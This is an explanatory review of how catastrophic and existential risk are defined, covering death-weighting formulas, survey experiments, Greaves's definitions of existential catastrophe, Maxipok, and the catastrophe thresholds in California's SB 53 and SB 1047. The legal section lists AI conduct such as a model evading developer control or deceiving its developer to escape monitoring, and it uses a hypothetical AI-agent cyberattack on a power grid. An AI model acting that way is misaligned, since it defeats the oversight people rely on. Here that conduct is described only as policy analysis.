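Many of the formulas that Slovic and colleagues rejected measure the badness of an accident by raising the number of deaths, *n*, to a power. With a power of 1.2, an accident that kills 1,000 people scores 1,000^1.2, or about 3,981. A thousand accidents that each kill one person score 1 apiece, or 1,000 in total. The same people could die in both cases, but the formula counts their deaths as about four times as bad if they die together. With a power of 1 the two scores are equal, and with a power below 1 the separate deaths score higher.

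*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) defines catastrophe without a threshold. Of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the more catastrophic is the one whose possible death tolls are more spread out. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk, and catastrophe acceptance is the opposite. This definition makes catastrophe entirely a matter of degree, and one risk can be more catastrophic than another even if each threatens only two people. Standard cost-benefit analysis ranks risks with the same expected deaths equally, because it multiplies expected deaths by a fixed sum of money per life.

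The choice of power matters a lot for extreme risks. The review quotes a thought experiment of Sunstein's that compares three problems. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50 percent chance of killing 400, and the third is certain to kill 200. Each has 200 expected deaths. The table gives the expected badness of each problem for three powers. Rheinberger estimated one of these powers, 0.84, from people's choices about road safety.

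| Risk | Power of 0.84 | Power of 1 | Power of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million: 200 million deaths | 9 | 200 | 9,146 |
| One in two: 400 deaths | 77 | 200 | 663 |
| Certain: 200 deaths | 86 | 200 | 577 |

Sunstein would deal with the first problem first, because losing two-thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That is surely correct, but further deaths could explain it without giving extra weight to deaths that come together. A country that lost two-thirds of its people would also lose much of its ability to feed and treat the rest, so more would die. If we count those deaths, a power of 1 is enough to make the first problem the worst. (Philosophers have a further argument, which Parfit made famous, for cases where *nobody* survives.) A power above 1 may be a rough substitute for tracing such consequences, in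 which case it would be better to trace them.

The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. If each flight has a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing, separate planes cut the probability of losing both leaders from one in a thousand to one in a million, but nearly double the probability of losing at least one. In other cases, dying together seems better. Thomas Schelling considered a family of four who must choose among four aircraft, one of which is defective, though nobody knows which. He thought they should fly together. Each person's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together almost eliminates the risk that some will have to mourn the others. Both examples depend on what the survivors will have lost, so neither gives us a reason to count grouped deaths as worse in themselves.

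A power other than 1 also has awkward implications for whom we should rescue. Suppose a collapsed building has killed 999 people and one more is trapped inside, while another person is trapped alone in a car, and we can save only one of them. With a power of 1.2, the thousandth death in the building would add about 4.8 to the total badness, and the death in the car would add 1. We should then save the person in the building, even if the person in the car were four times as likely to survive the rescue. With a power of 0.84, the thousandth death would add only about 0.28, so we should favor the person in the car. Neither preference seems defensible, because the 999 are dead whatever we do.

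Economists call a measure non-separable if its ranking of the options can depend on people the decision doesn't affect. Rheinberger and Treich show that the familiar measures of social welfare they examine are neutral about catastrophe, and that those sensitive to it are non-separable. This is a strong reason to keep the power at 1 when measuring the loss to the victims, and to account for bereavement, disorder and lost institutions separately. With a power of 1, the 60 deaths in the power-grid attack count as 60, compared with 136 at a power of 1.2 and 31 at a power of 0.84.

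### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

In 1980, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney identified a problem for anyone who still wants to avoid large death tolls. If people's risks are independent, sharing those risks equally makes large death tolls more likely.

Two people are enough to show this. Suppose their probabilities of dying are *p* + *e* and *p* − *e*, so that *e* measures how unequal the risks are. The expected number of deaths is 2*p* whatever *e* is. The probability that both die is the product of the two:

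(*p* + *e*)(*p* − *e*) = *p*² − *e*²

If two people face independent risks of death of *p* + *e* and *p* − *e*, the probability that both die is *p*² − *e*², and the probability that neither dies is (1 − *p*)² − *e*². Both probabilities are greatest when *e* is zero, so equal risks produce the widest spread in the number of deaths. If each person has a 10 percent risk, both die with a probability of 1 percent. If one has a 15 percent risk and the other 5 percent, that probability falls to 0.75 percent. Putting as much of the risk as possible on one person therefore minimizes the chance of a double death. In the extreme case where one death is expected, we could let each person run a 50 percent risk, which kills both a quarter of the time, or choose one to die.

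The conflict depends on the assumption that the two people's risks are independent, as Rheinberger and Treich point out. If a coin toss decides which of them will die, each faces a 50 percent risk, and the death toll is always exactly one. A commander who must send one of two soldiers on a fatal mission can draw lots. But officials can rarely distribute the risks from chemical plants and power stations this way, so the conflict often remains in practice. The coin toss also still leaves one person dead and the other alive. People who object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances may prefer a single toss that kills both or neither, which is the most catastrophic of the three options.

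### What people choose

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even when the small ones did more harm in total. Some European regulators have built this attitude into their limits on how often accidents of each size may happen. For example, if a regulator tolerates accidents that kill 10 or more people once in 100 years, a neutral limit for accidents that kill 100 or more would be once in 1,000 years, while a catastrophe-averse limit might be once in 10,000 years.

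Most experiments suggest that the public has the opposite preference. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 results from studies that asked people to choose between risks to others' lives. Thirteen indicate catastrophe acceptance, three indicate aversion and three are mixed. In one of the most direct tests, Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single London Underground accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. Twenty percent thought the single accident was worse, and 67 percent thought the separate accidents were.

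Other results are harder to interpret. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked 53 people how to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders at risk from a disease. They could give everyone a low dose, leaving each with an independent 10 percent chance of dying, or give 50 people a double dose and the other 50 nothing, leaving risks of 5 and 15 percent. All but one chose equal doses. The review counts this as catastrophe acceptance because equal risks make the death toll more variable, as Keeney's result implies. But the difference is tiny (a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96), and the participants' choices almost perfectly matched their views of which option was fairer. They probably wanted to be fair and did not notice the difference in variability.

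The wording of a question can reverse the answer. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people, and one program will certainly save 200 while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone. Of the respondents, 72 percent chose the certain option when the description mentioned lives saved, but 78 percent chose the gamble when it mentioned deaths. When James Druckman later described both the deaths and the lives saved, 43 percent chose the certain option. These answers give little sign of a settled attitude toward catastrophe.

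Attitudes to catastrophe also seem to depend on the hazard and on who is asked. A study of energy policy found aversion to nuclear catastrophes, whereas Rheinberger's found acceptance of catastrophic road accidents, over which drivers feel they have some control. Twenty-two senior French administrators were strongly averse to catastrophe, but their answers may have reflected their responsibility for local safety. In Sweden, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each, while administrators were divided.

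People may prefer preventing deaths in separate accidents partly because 1,000 deaths do not feel ten times as bad as 100. They may also hold officials more responsible for repeated accidents. Rheinberger's participants said that a planner should answer for many small accidents, but that rare large ones were random. This fits the idea that accidents are signals, since 25 separate accidents on one railway suggest bad management more clearly than a single crash does. People who called the separate accidents worse may have been judging the railway's management more than the deaths.

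None of these choices had real consequences, and most involved fewer than 1,000 people. Manghi and Di Cagno (2025), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, designed a laboratory test with participants' own earnings at stake. Participants face a 5 percent chance of losing everything they have earned so far, and state the most they would pay to cancel it. In one condition the loss would affect only the participant, and in the other it would affect everyone or no one. The hypothesis is that people regard the same loss as less severe when others share it. Earlier studies had found that people were less willing to buy earthquake insurance when the danger was described as a threat to the whole community. But a participant who thinks the shared loss is just as severe might still offer less to cancel it, because they mind it less when nobody else in the room would be better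 off. An experiment about earnings also cannot reproduce the worst feature of a real shared disaster, which is that the neighbors who would have helped have lost their homes too.

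## Global and existential catastrophe

A region struck by disaster can get help from other regions. A global catastrophe may leave few places able to send help, and an existential catastrophe destroys humanity's future, leaving no prospect of recovery. Debates about global catastrophes are mostly about how many deaths are enough to count as one, while philosophers still disagree about what kind of loss an existential catastrophe involves.

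### Ten million deaths or a tenth of humanity

Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They do not count an event that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, such as a major earthquake. They would count one that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, such as an influenza pandemic, even if some region escapes unharmed. They leave the range in between undecided.

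The power-grid attack, with 60 deaths and $1.2 billion in property damage, is well below both lower figures. An event that killed a million people would be in the undecided range. Seth Baum (2009), reviewing the book, took the upper figures as the definition, under which a million deaths would not be enough.

Bostrom and Cirkovic's historical examples of global catastrophes include the Black Death, the two world wars and the Taiping Rebellion, which took place in China. "Global" therefore seems to describe the amount of harm more than its geographic spread. But they class a genocide as local in their grid of scope and intensity, even though their examples also include the Nazi genocides.

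Other researchers set the threshold as a share of the world's population. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, set it at the deaths of about a tenth of humanity, or a comparable impact. The Forecasting Research Institute also used 10 percent when it asked experts and skilled forecasters to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, this means 800 million deaths, or 80 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper figure. COVID-19, with around 15 million excess deaths in its first two years, was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's standard but killed only about 0.2 percent of humanity. Even the Second World War killed only roughly 3 percent. The 10 percent threshold is better for identifying events that could threaten civilization, but it is too high for deciding which disasters deserve a worldwide response.

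The U.S. Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 sets no numerical threshold. It covers events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". DeepMind's description of severe harm uses much the same words, and under either definition readers can disagree about whether ten million deaths would qualify. An earlier bill in Congress also mentioned events that would "destroy" civilization, but dropping the word changed little, since destroying civilization also harms it.

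The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) use both terms in the same way in the risk assessment that the Act required. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would therefore be at most a global catastrophe under American law, though many researchers would call it an existential one.

### Extinction and outcomes as bad as extinction

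The philosopher Hilary Greaves examines alternative definitions of existential catastrophe in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She revises the simplest one, the extinction of the human species, to the *premature* extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. She adds "premature" because the universe will eventually be unable to support life, and it would be no catastrophe for humanity to survive until then. The revised definition refers to intelligent, sentient life rather than to humans because humans might evolve into another species, or be replaced by beings who are just as intelligent and just as capable of happiness. It also doesn't count it as a catastrophe if people leave an uninhabitable Earth and live well on other planets.

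Under the revised definition, the death of every human being might not count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that complex life on Earth may have about a billion years left, which might be long enough for another intelligent species to evolve. If one did, intelligent life from Earth would not have gone extinct permanently. They stress that there is no guarantee this would happen.

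A more serious problem is that some disasters might be about as bad as extinction even though people survive. A nuclear war could reduce the survivors to subsistence, with no advanced civilization ever emerging again. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to control the world permanently and make most future people's lives miserable. To include these cases, Greaves uses premature extinction as a benchmark and counts any event that is nearly as bad, or worse. This works only if premature extinction is extremely bad, which some philosophers deny.

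### The person helped across the road

On an ex post definition, based on what an event actually leads to, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by how much worse things would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This measure excludes value that has nothing to do with humanity, such as the pleasures of distant aliens.

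If a totalitarian regime took over the world, people living at the time could not be certain that this was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might collapse after ten years. They could still say that it probably was one. The ex post definition also has odd results when small actions have large, unforeseeable effects. For example, it would count helping somebody across the road as an existential catastrophe if the delay changed who met whom and which children were born, and a descendant of one of those children established a permanent dictatorship a century later.

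Greaves finds this strange but not obviously wrong. It wouldn't follow that anyone should spend money to stop people from helping each other across roads, because refusing to help might just as easily have led to a dictatorship. Still, it seems more natural to say that your act was harmless in itself and unluckily caused a catastrophe.

Greaves rejects the requirement that a catastrophe's badness lie within the event itself, because it would exclude the central examples of existential catastrophe. Most of the harm of a permanent dictatorship comes long after the takeover, and the main loss from an early extinction is the future that people would otherwise have had. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would meet the requirement, because the deaths are naturally part of what we mean by the tsunami.

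Another way to fix the definition is to count only losses that follow from the event in a reasonably predictable way. That would exclude the case of the person helped across the road and include the takeover. But if predictability matters, defining existential catastrophe by expected value is simpler, as Greaves does next.

### Causing a loss and learning of one

On the ex ante definition, an existential catastrophe is an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. Greaves prefers to calculate expected value using evidential probabilities, meaning those that the available evidence supports. The definition also needs an account of how an event "brings about" this loss. We can't rely on whether people's estimates of the future fall after the event, because extinction would leave nobody to make an estimate.

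Greaves describes a regime that takes over the world and secretly has AI technology that makes it impossible to overthrow. People outside the regime's inner circle reasonably hope that it will collapse. If they later learn about the technology, the expected value of the future, given their evidence, falls sharply. But the existential catastrophe seems to have happened earlier, when the regime took power.

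We can put invented numbers on this. Suppose people think there is a 10 percent chance that the regime is permanent, in which case the future is worth nothing, and a 90 percent chance that it will soon fall, in which case the future is worth 100. Suppose also that convincing evidence of permanence would almost never appear unless the regime really was permanent. There are two ways to take account of the discovery:

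| | Probability that the regime is permanent | Expected value of the future |
|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 10% | 90 |
| Conditioning on the discovery | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |
| Imaging on the discovery | 10% | 90 |

Conditioning, the ordinary way of learning from evidence, discards every possibility in which the discovery does not happen and rescales the rest, so nearly all the remaining probability goes to a permanent regime. Imaging estimates what would happen if people made the discovery, given what the discovery could cause. It moves the probability of each possibility to the nearest version in which the evidence appears. Where the regime is weak, it stays weak and people have misleading evidence. Finding a document can't make a dictatorship permanent, so imaging leaves the expected value at 90.

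Philosophers use the same distinction in Newcomb's problem, where taking only one of two boxes is strong evidence that it contains a fortune but cannot put the money there. Greaves's condition, with imaging, is that an event *C* is an existential catastrophe if:

*V* − *V*(*C*) > *α* × (*V* − *V*(*X*))

Here *V* is the expected value on the present evidence, *V*(*C*) is the expected value after imaging on *C*, and *X* is immediate, painless extinction. The fraction *α* is somewhat arbitrary. Greaves suggests that it could be 90 percent, though 50 percent would also be reasonable.

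Imaging also gives a sensible result for the power-grid attack, because the loss it attributes to the attack excludes any danger from AI agents that the attack merely reveals.

The formula's result for the takeover itself is less satisfying because it depends on how we describe the event. Before the takeover, people would think a global dictatorship had only a 10 percent chance of lasting, so "a dictatorship seizes the world" might reduce the expected value by 10 percent. "A permanent dictatorship seizes the world" would eliminate all of it. If *α* is 50 percent, the same historical event is an existential catastrophe under the second description but not the first.

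Greaves considers avoiding this by using objective chances instead of evidential probabilities. Once the regime has its technology, the chance that it will last is close to 1 whatever anyone believes, so the expected value falls at the takeover and hardly changes at the discovery. These can't be the chances in fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a chance of 1. They would have to come from some higher-level description, like the one President Kennedy used when he put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Greaves leans toward evidential probabilities because it is unclear which level of description to choose.

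Evidential probabilities also make it hard to classify past events as existential catastrophes. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so imaging on the takeover changes nothing, and it seems not to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves replies that we should judge the takeover by the evidence people had before it happened. This seems right, since we would judge any other past gamble by the odds at the time.

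### Permanent losses

Kennedy's estimate also shows why a definition might require the loss to be permanent. If a nuclear war in 1962 would have ended civilization for good, the crisis temporarily reduced humanity's expected future by a third to a half. Calling those two weeks an existential catastrophe would be odd, because the danger passed and most people's lives went on as before.

Greaves gives the example of a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century, all of whom live in torment. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life returns to normal after the sadist dies. This could reduce total value as much as extinction would. Greaves's preferred definition excludes this case because it requires the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of expected value. The requirement is practical, since the disasters that worry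 researchers all lower the value of humanity's whole future. But anyone who faced such a sadist would have as much reason to stop him as to prevent extinction. The requirement is useful for directing research, but it doesn't imply that a short disaster must be less bad.

### Bostrom, Ord and Cotton-Barratt

Most researchers define existential catastrophe by the loss of potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* already included both extinction and the destruction of potential. His later *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) defines it as premature extinction or the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable development. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He did not list extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential.

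Greaves thinks that whether an outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity's "potential" means. It might mean the value of the best future still possible. But suppose a world dictatorship has a 99 percent chance of lasting until humanity dies out and a 1 percent chance of being overthrown. The best possible future is as good as before, so by this definition humanity has lost none of its potential, even though it has lost nearly all hope of a good future.

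"Potential" might instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible from now on. This also gives the wrong result, because many of the scenarios people fear involve humanity behaving badly. A dictatorship that people could easily overthrow if they acted wisely would barely reduce potential in this sense, even though it may last forever because they never act. Greaves concludes that the best reading of "potential" is expected value, in which case it would be clearer to use the term "expected value".

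In 2015, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves adds "of the future of humanity", so that our loss doesn't count as small if there is much more value elsewhere in the universe, as it would on the proportional view of importance. Ord and Cotton-Barratt also named the opposite kind of event an existential eucatastrophe. The origin of life and the industrial revolution may have been examples.

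The idea of a eucatastrophe helps describe the case of the dictatorship that people have a 1 percent chance of escaping. Suppose a free future is worth 100 and life under the regime is worth 0. The takeover lowers the expected value from 100 to 1, which is an existential catastrophe. If people then overthrow the regime, the value returns to 100, which is an existential eucatastrophe. If they instead lose their last chance of escape, the value falls from 1 to 0. By Greaves's formula this is a second existential catastrophe, because all the remaining value is lost, although the loss is only 1/99 as large as the first. Under a definition based on fractions, losses of very different sizes can therefore both count as existential catastrophes.

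### Peace, a war that kills 99 percent and a war that kills everyone

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference in badness is between peace and the first war, but he believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater. Civilization began only a few thousand years ago, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so nearly all of human history may still be to come. Extinction would rule out that future, whereas survivors of the first war could rebuild.

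With today's population of 8 billion, the first war kills 7.92 billion people, and the second also kills the remaining 80 million. If the survivors of the first war would have a trillion descendants, the additional loss of life in the second war, counting those descendants, is about 126 times the loss in the first. This figure depends on whether the survivors recover. If they had only a 40 percent chance of rebuilding, the first war would destroy 60 percent of the expected future and would be an existential catastrophe with *α* set at 50 percent.

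Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about public opinion in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), a series of experiments with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity and one that kills everyone. They thought that humanity should try to prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad. They saw a greater difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80 percent than between that and extinction.

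More people agreed with Parfit that extinction is uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, or when the catastrophe sterilized people without killing them. Asking people to consider the long-term consequences also increased agreement. When participants were told that survival would lead to a utopian future, most of them did find extinction uniquely bad.

The sterilization result suggests that the deaths themselves explain much of the original answer, since removing them made people pay more attention to the lost future. Using 80 percent should, if anything, have made people more likely to agree with Parfit, because the last step then adds 1.6 billion deaths, compared with 80 million in his own example. The experiments don't show that people were mistaken, because someone who considers the future carefully might still deny that failing to create happy people is comparable to killing 7.92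 billion.

### If survival is not clearly good

Whether Parfit is right depends largely on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist. On the total view, value is the sum of everyone's welfare, so a trillion good lives add an enormous amount. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On a simple version, people who never come to exist are not worse off, so the two wars differ only by the last 80 million deaths. The step from peace to the first war is then 99 times as large as the step from the first to the second. Greaves notes that there are several kinds of person-affecting approach, so it is less clear what they imply about extinction in general.

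Under average utilitarianism, extinction is bad if future people would have been better off than the average person so far. If a trillion future people would have had exactly average lives, losing all of them would make no difference on this view. Some philosophers think premature extinction would be terrible for reasons unrelated to total welfare, so someone can reject the total view and still think extinction would be terrible.

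The weight we give to suffering can change whether losing the future would be a catastrophe, even if we agree on what that future would contain. Suppose each future life would contain three units of happiness and two of suffering. If we weight them equally, each life adds one unit of value. If suffering counts twice as much as happiness, each life subtracts one unit, and a trillion such lives would make the world much worse. Critics can object that the second weighting would also make many ordinary lives today bad on balance, which few of the people living them believe.

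Others think that humans harm animals so much that early extinction would be good overall, even on the total view. People who expect the future to be good can also be unsure about it. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025) of an online debate among effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, the commenter zdgroff judged the future's value to be positive, "but not robustly so".

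This affects the definition as well as Parfit's comparison. Suppose we think the future is worth −10 on balance and extinction is worth 0. With *α* at 50 percent, the right-hand side of Greaves's formula is −5. A harmless event such as a sneeze causes a loss of 0, which is greater than −5, so it counts as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that anyone who doubts that extinction is bad needs another benchmark. Someone who doubts it because of the harm humans do to animals, for example, could use the intrinsic value of human lives alone.

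People with these views may still agree that a permanent, miserable dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. A purely descriptive definition, like the one in the American law, avoids disputes about value but refers only to extinction, so it excludes such a dictatorship.

### Saving the world while making it worse

Even someone who is confident that survival is good has to decide how much attention existential catastrophe deserves. Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok, under which people trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by researchers at Forethought, argues against making that probability the sole priority.

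In the main example, terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1 percent to zero, but it would permanently restrict freedom and diversity, making the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because a 5 percent loss is too small to be an existential catastrophe.

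*Beyond Existential Risk* separates two ways for an action to improve on a baseline:

improvement = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and the subscripts *x* and *b* refer to the action and the baseline. The first term is the benefit from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit from making a surviving world better. For the world government, the first term is 0.01 × 100, or 1, and the second is 1 × (95 − 100), or −5. The government therefore lowers the expected value of the future by 4.

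Following Maxipok would rarely be a mistake if nearly every possible future were either almost worthless or close to the same very high value. One reason to believe this is that any decent civilization might eventually discover what is good and pursue it. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. A commenter on the online summary *Against Maxipok* replied that people who want to do whatever is right should come to agree as they share their evidence. Their agreement would help only if they ended up in charge.

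Value may also have a ceiling so low that almost any good future would come close to it. A hundred billion people living freely and happily seems close to the best we could want. But a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad, so there may be no similar limit on how bad a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* estimates that humanity could reach about 10²² star systems. If one happy solar system were near the ceiling, but suffering across all 10²² systems were 10²² times as bad as suffering in one, even a minuscule chance of the worst future could make survival bad in expectation.

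The same commenter doubted that vast numbers of people would have lives not worth living, since they could choose to die, but made an exception for suffering deliberately created to threaten others. This reasoning also seems too optimistic for victims of a regime that prevents them from dying, and for animals, which can't make such a choice.

Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than typical uses, so that only a civilization devoted to the best use achieves much. *Beyond Existential Risk* leaves this open but points out that different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If groups that put their share to the best use controlled a third of all resources, the future would have about a third of its possible value. The commenter also objected that with a great many groups, their differences would average out, and nobody could change the average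 much. But with only a few groups, a small change in who controls what could matter a great deal.

Any such change has to last. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping exact copies of themselves, and that star systems may be easy to defend, so the first division of space could be permanent. It considers some kind of permanent arrangement this century at least as likely as extinction. The same commenter pointed out that AI systems would keep gathering evidence, which might change how they understood their own goals. No one has tested either claim over a relevant timescale.

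Owen Cotton-Barratt, who proposed the definition based on expected value with Ord, replied that a rule of thumb can't be true or false and should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions than its rivals. He also suggested a weaker version of the all-or-nothing claim, in which most permanent arrangements that move us away from the best outcomes leave a future less than 10 percent as good as it would otherwise have been. Those arrangements would then be existential catastrophes themselves, so following Maxipok would already mean trying to prevent them. Another commenter argued that rival governments can agree not to destroy the world more easily than they can agree on which values to make permanent.

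The disagreement is partly about how much value must be lost. Forethought's *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series, calls only a near-total loss of value an existential catastrophe. It distinguishes "surviving", the probability of avoiding such a loss this century, from "flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid it. An event that destroyed 60 percent of the future's value would reduce flourishing under this definition, but it would be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's formula with *α* at 50 percent.

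The central idea of the series, as stated in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, is that humanity may be closer to certain survival than to the best future it could achieve. If humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving but would then achieve only 10 percent of what is possible, the expected value is 8 percent of the maximum. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise this to 10 percent, while doubling flourishing would raise it to 16 percent. These figures are invented, and the choice between the two improvements also depends on which is easier to make.

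*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that people concerned with the long term should work on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent, a threshold 500 times smaller than a loss of 50 percent. Decisions about world government would easily qualify, and decisions about the legal rights of digital minds might too, even if neither could cause an existential catastrophe.

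## Catastrophe thresholds in AI law and company policy

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a risk can count as catastrophic if a powerful AI model could carry out, unsupervised, a cyberattack that kills 51 people. Such an attack would make almost no difference to humanity's long-term future. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a milder word, "severe", only for harms that kill or gravely injure about 40 times as many people. The purpose of each definition helps explain the difference. Legislators used theirs mainly to decide what companies must disclose, while OpenAI uses its own to decide which models need strong safeguards.

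### California's definition, clause by clause

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI policy documents, gives the enacted text. A "catastrophic risk" has to meet six conditions:

1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.
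3. This activity will "materially contribute" to the harm.
4. The harm is either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, its conduct must be a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

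Under the first condition, a risk is judged before any harm occurs, but the law sets no probability at which a risk becomes material. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model will help someone kill 1,000 people. One lawyer might call the risk immaterial because the expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year, while another might call it material because 1,000 people could die.

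Because the definition includes the word "storage", a model can pose a catastrophic risk before anyone releases it, for instance if thieves could steal it from the developer's servers. The minimum of 10²⁶ operations narrows the definition by excluding smaller models, however dangerous they are. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and may need a further law. Whether harm counts as catastrophic therefore depends on its cause as well as its size, so a winter storm or a team of human hackers could kill 500 people without meeting the definition.

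The phrase "materially contribute" avoids a problem that simultaneous attacks pose for counterfactual accounts of harm, since both attacks presumably contribute to the death toll even if either alone would have caused it. The law does not define how large a contribution must be to count as material. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, but this adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

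Another exclusion brings the counterfactual back by leaving out risks from information that anyone could find in substantially similar form in a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models). A company can therefore claim the exclusion if its model's answer is in a library book, but not merely because a rival's model gives the same answer. This is the right baseline for the case of three companies whose models would each enable the same attack. However, the exclusion covers only information, not what a model does by itself.

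The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces used a frontier model in a lawful strike that killed 1,000 people, the strike would not count. This exclusion reflects the limits of a state's authority more than any view about how bad the deaths were.

The casualty threshold is more than 50 victims. The natural reading is that deaths and serious injuries are counted together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would qualify, but the law does not define a serious injury. Property includes intangible property, so stolen trade secrets could presumably count toward the $1 billion threshold. A fall in share prices would not count, even if an AI agent caused a $2 trillion fall by shutting down a stock exchange. Lost wages and sales after a blackout are harder to classify, because they are economic losses but not obviously losses of property.

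These conditions are easy to misread. *California's SB 53*, a guide to the law from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the threshold as "50 or more" people, but the law says more than 50. The guide also lists help with weapons, unsupervised crime and evading control as alternatives to the deaths and damage. The law requires both the harm and one of the listed kinds of conduct. By the guide's reading, a model that evaded its developer's control for an hour and harmed nobody could pose a catastrophic risk.

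The law covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful oversight. If hackers use a frontier model as an assistant and approve each of its steps, an attack that brings down a power grid and kills 500 people doesn't fit any of the listed kinds of conduct. DeepMind and OpenAI both have thresholds for AI-assisted cyberattacks, so their definitions are broader than the law's in this respect.

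### When a developer has to report

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law does not prohibit releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

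All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and a person is killed or hurt as a result
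- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- developers or users lose control of a model and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The threshold for reporting is therefore one injury in some cases and none in others. But the rules seem to have a gap for deliberate misuse. Suppose the group in the power-grid example had ordinary access to the agent, and the blackout killed 45 people and destroyed $900 million of property. Because nobody stole the model and it did what its users wanted, the developer would have to report the attack only if it counted as the materialization of a catastrophic risk. On a strict reading it doesn't, because the harm is below both figures. Yet the developer would have to report a loss of control that broke one person's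 arm. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring reports of any death to which a model materially contributed.

### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

The definition developed from SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators, describes the bill as it stood that June. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or serious or violent felonies that a model committed autonomously. For cyberattacks, the bill added up the harm from related incidents. Other grave harms to public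 safety and security of comparable severity also counted. The analysis gives no number for mass casualties.

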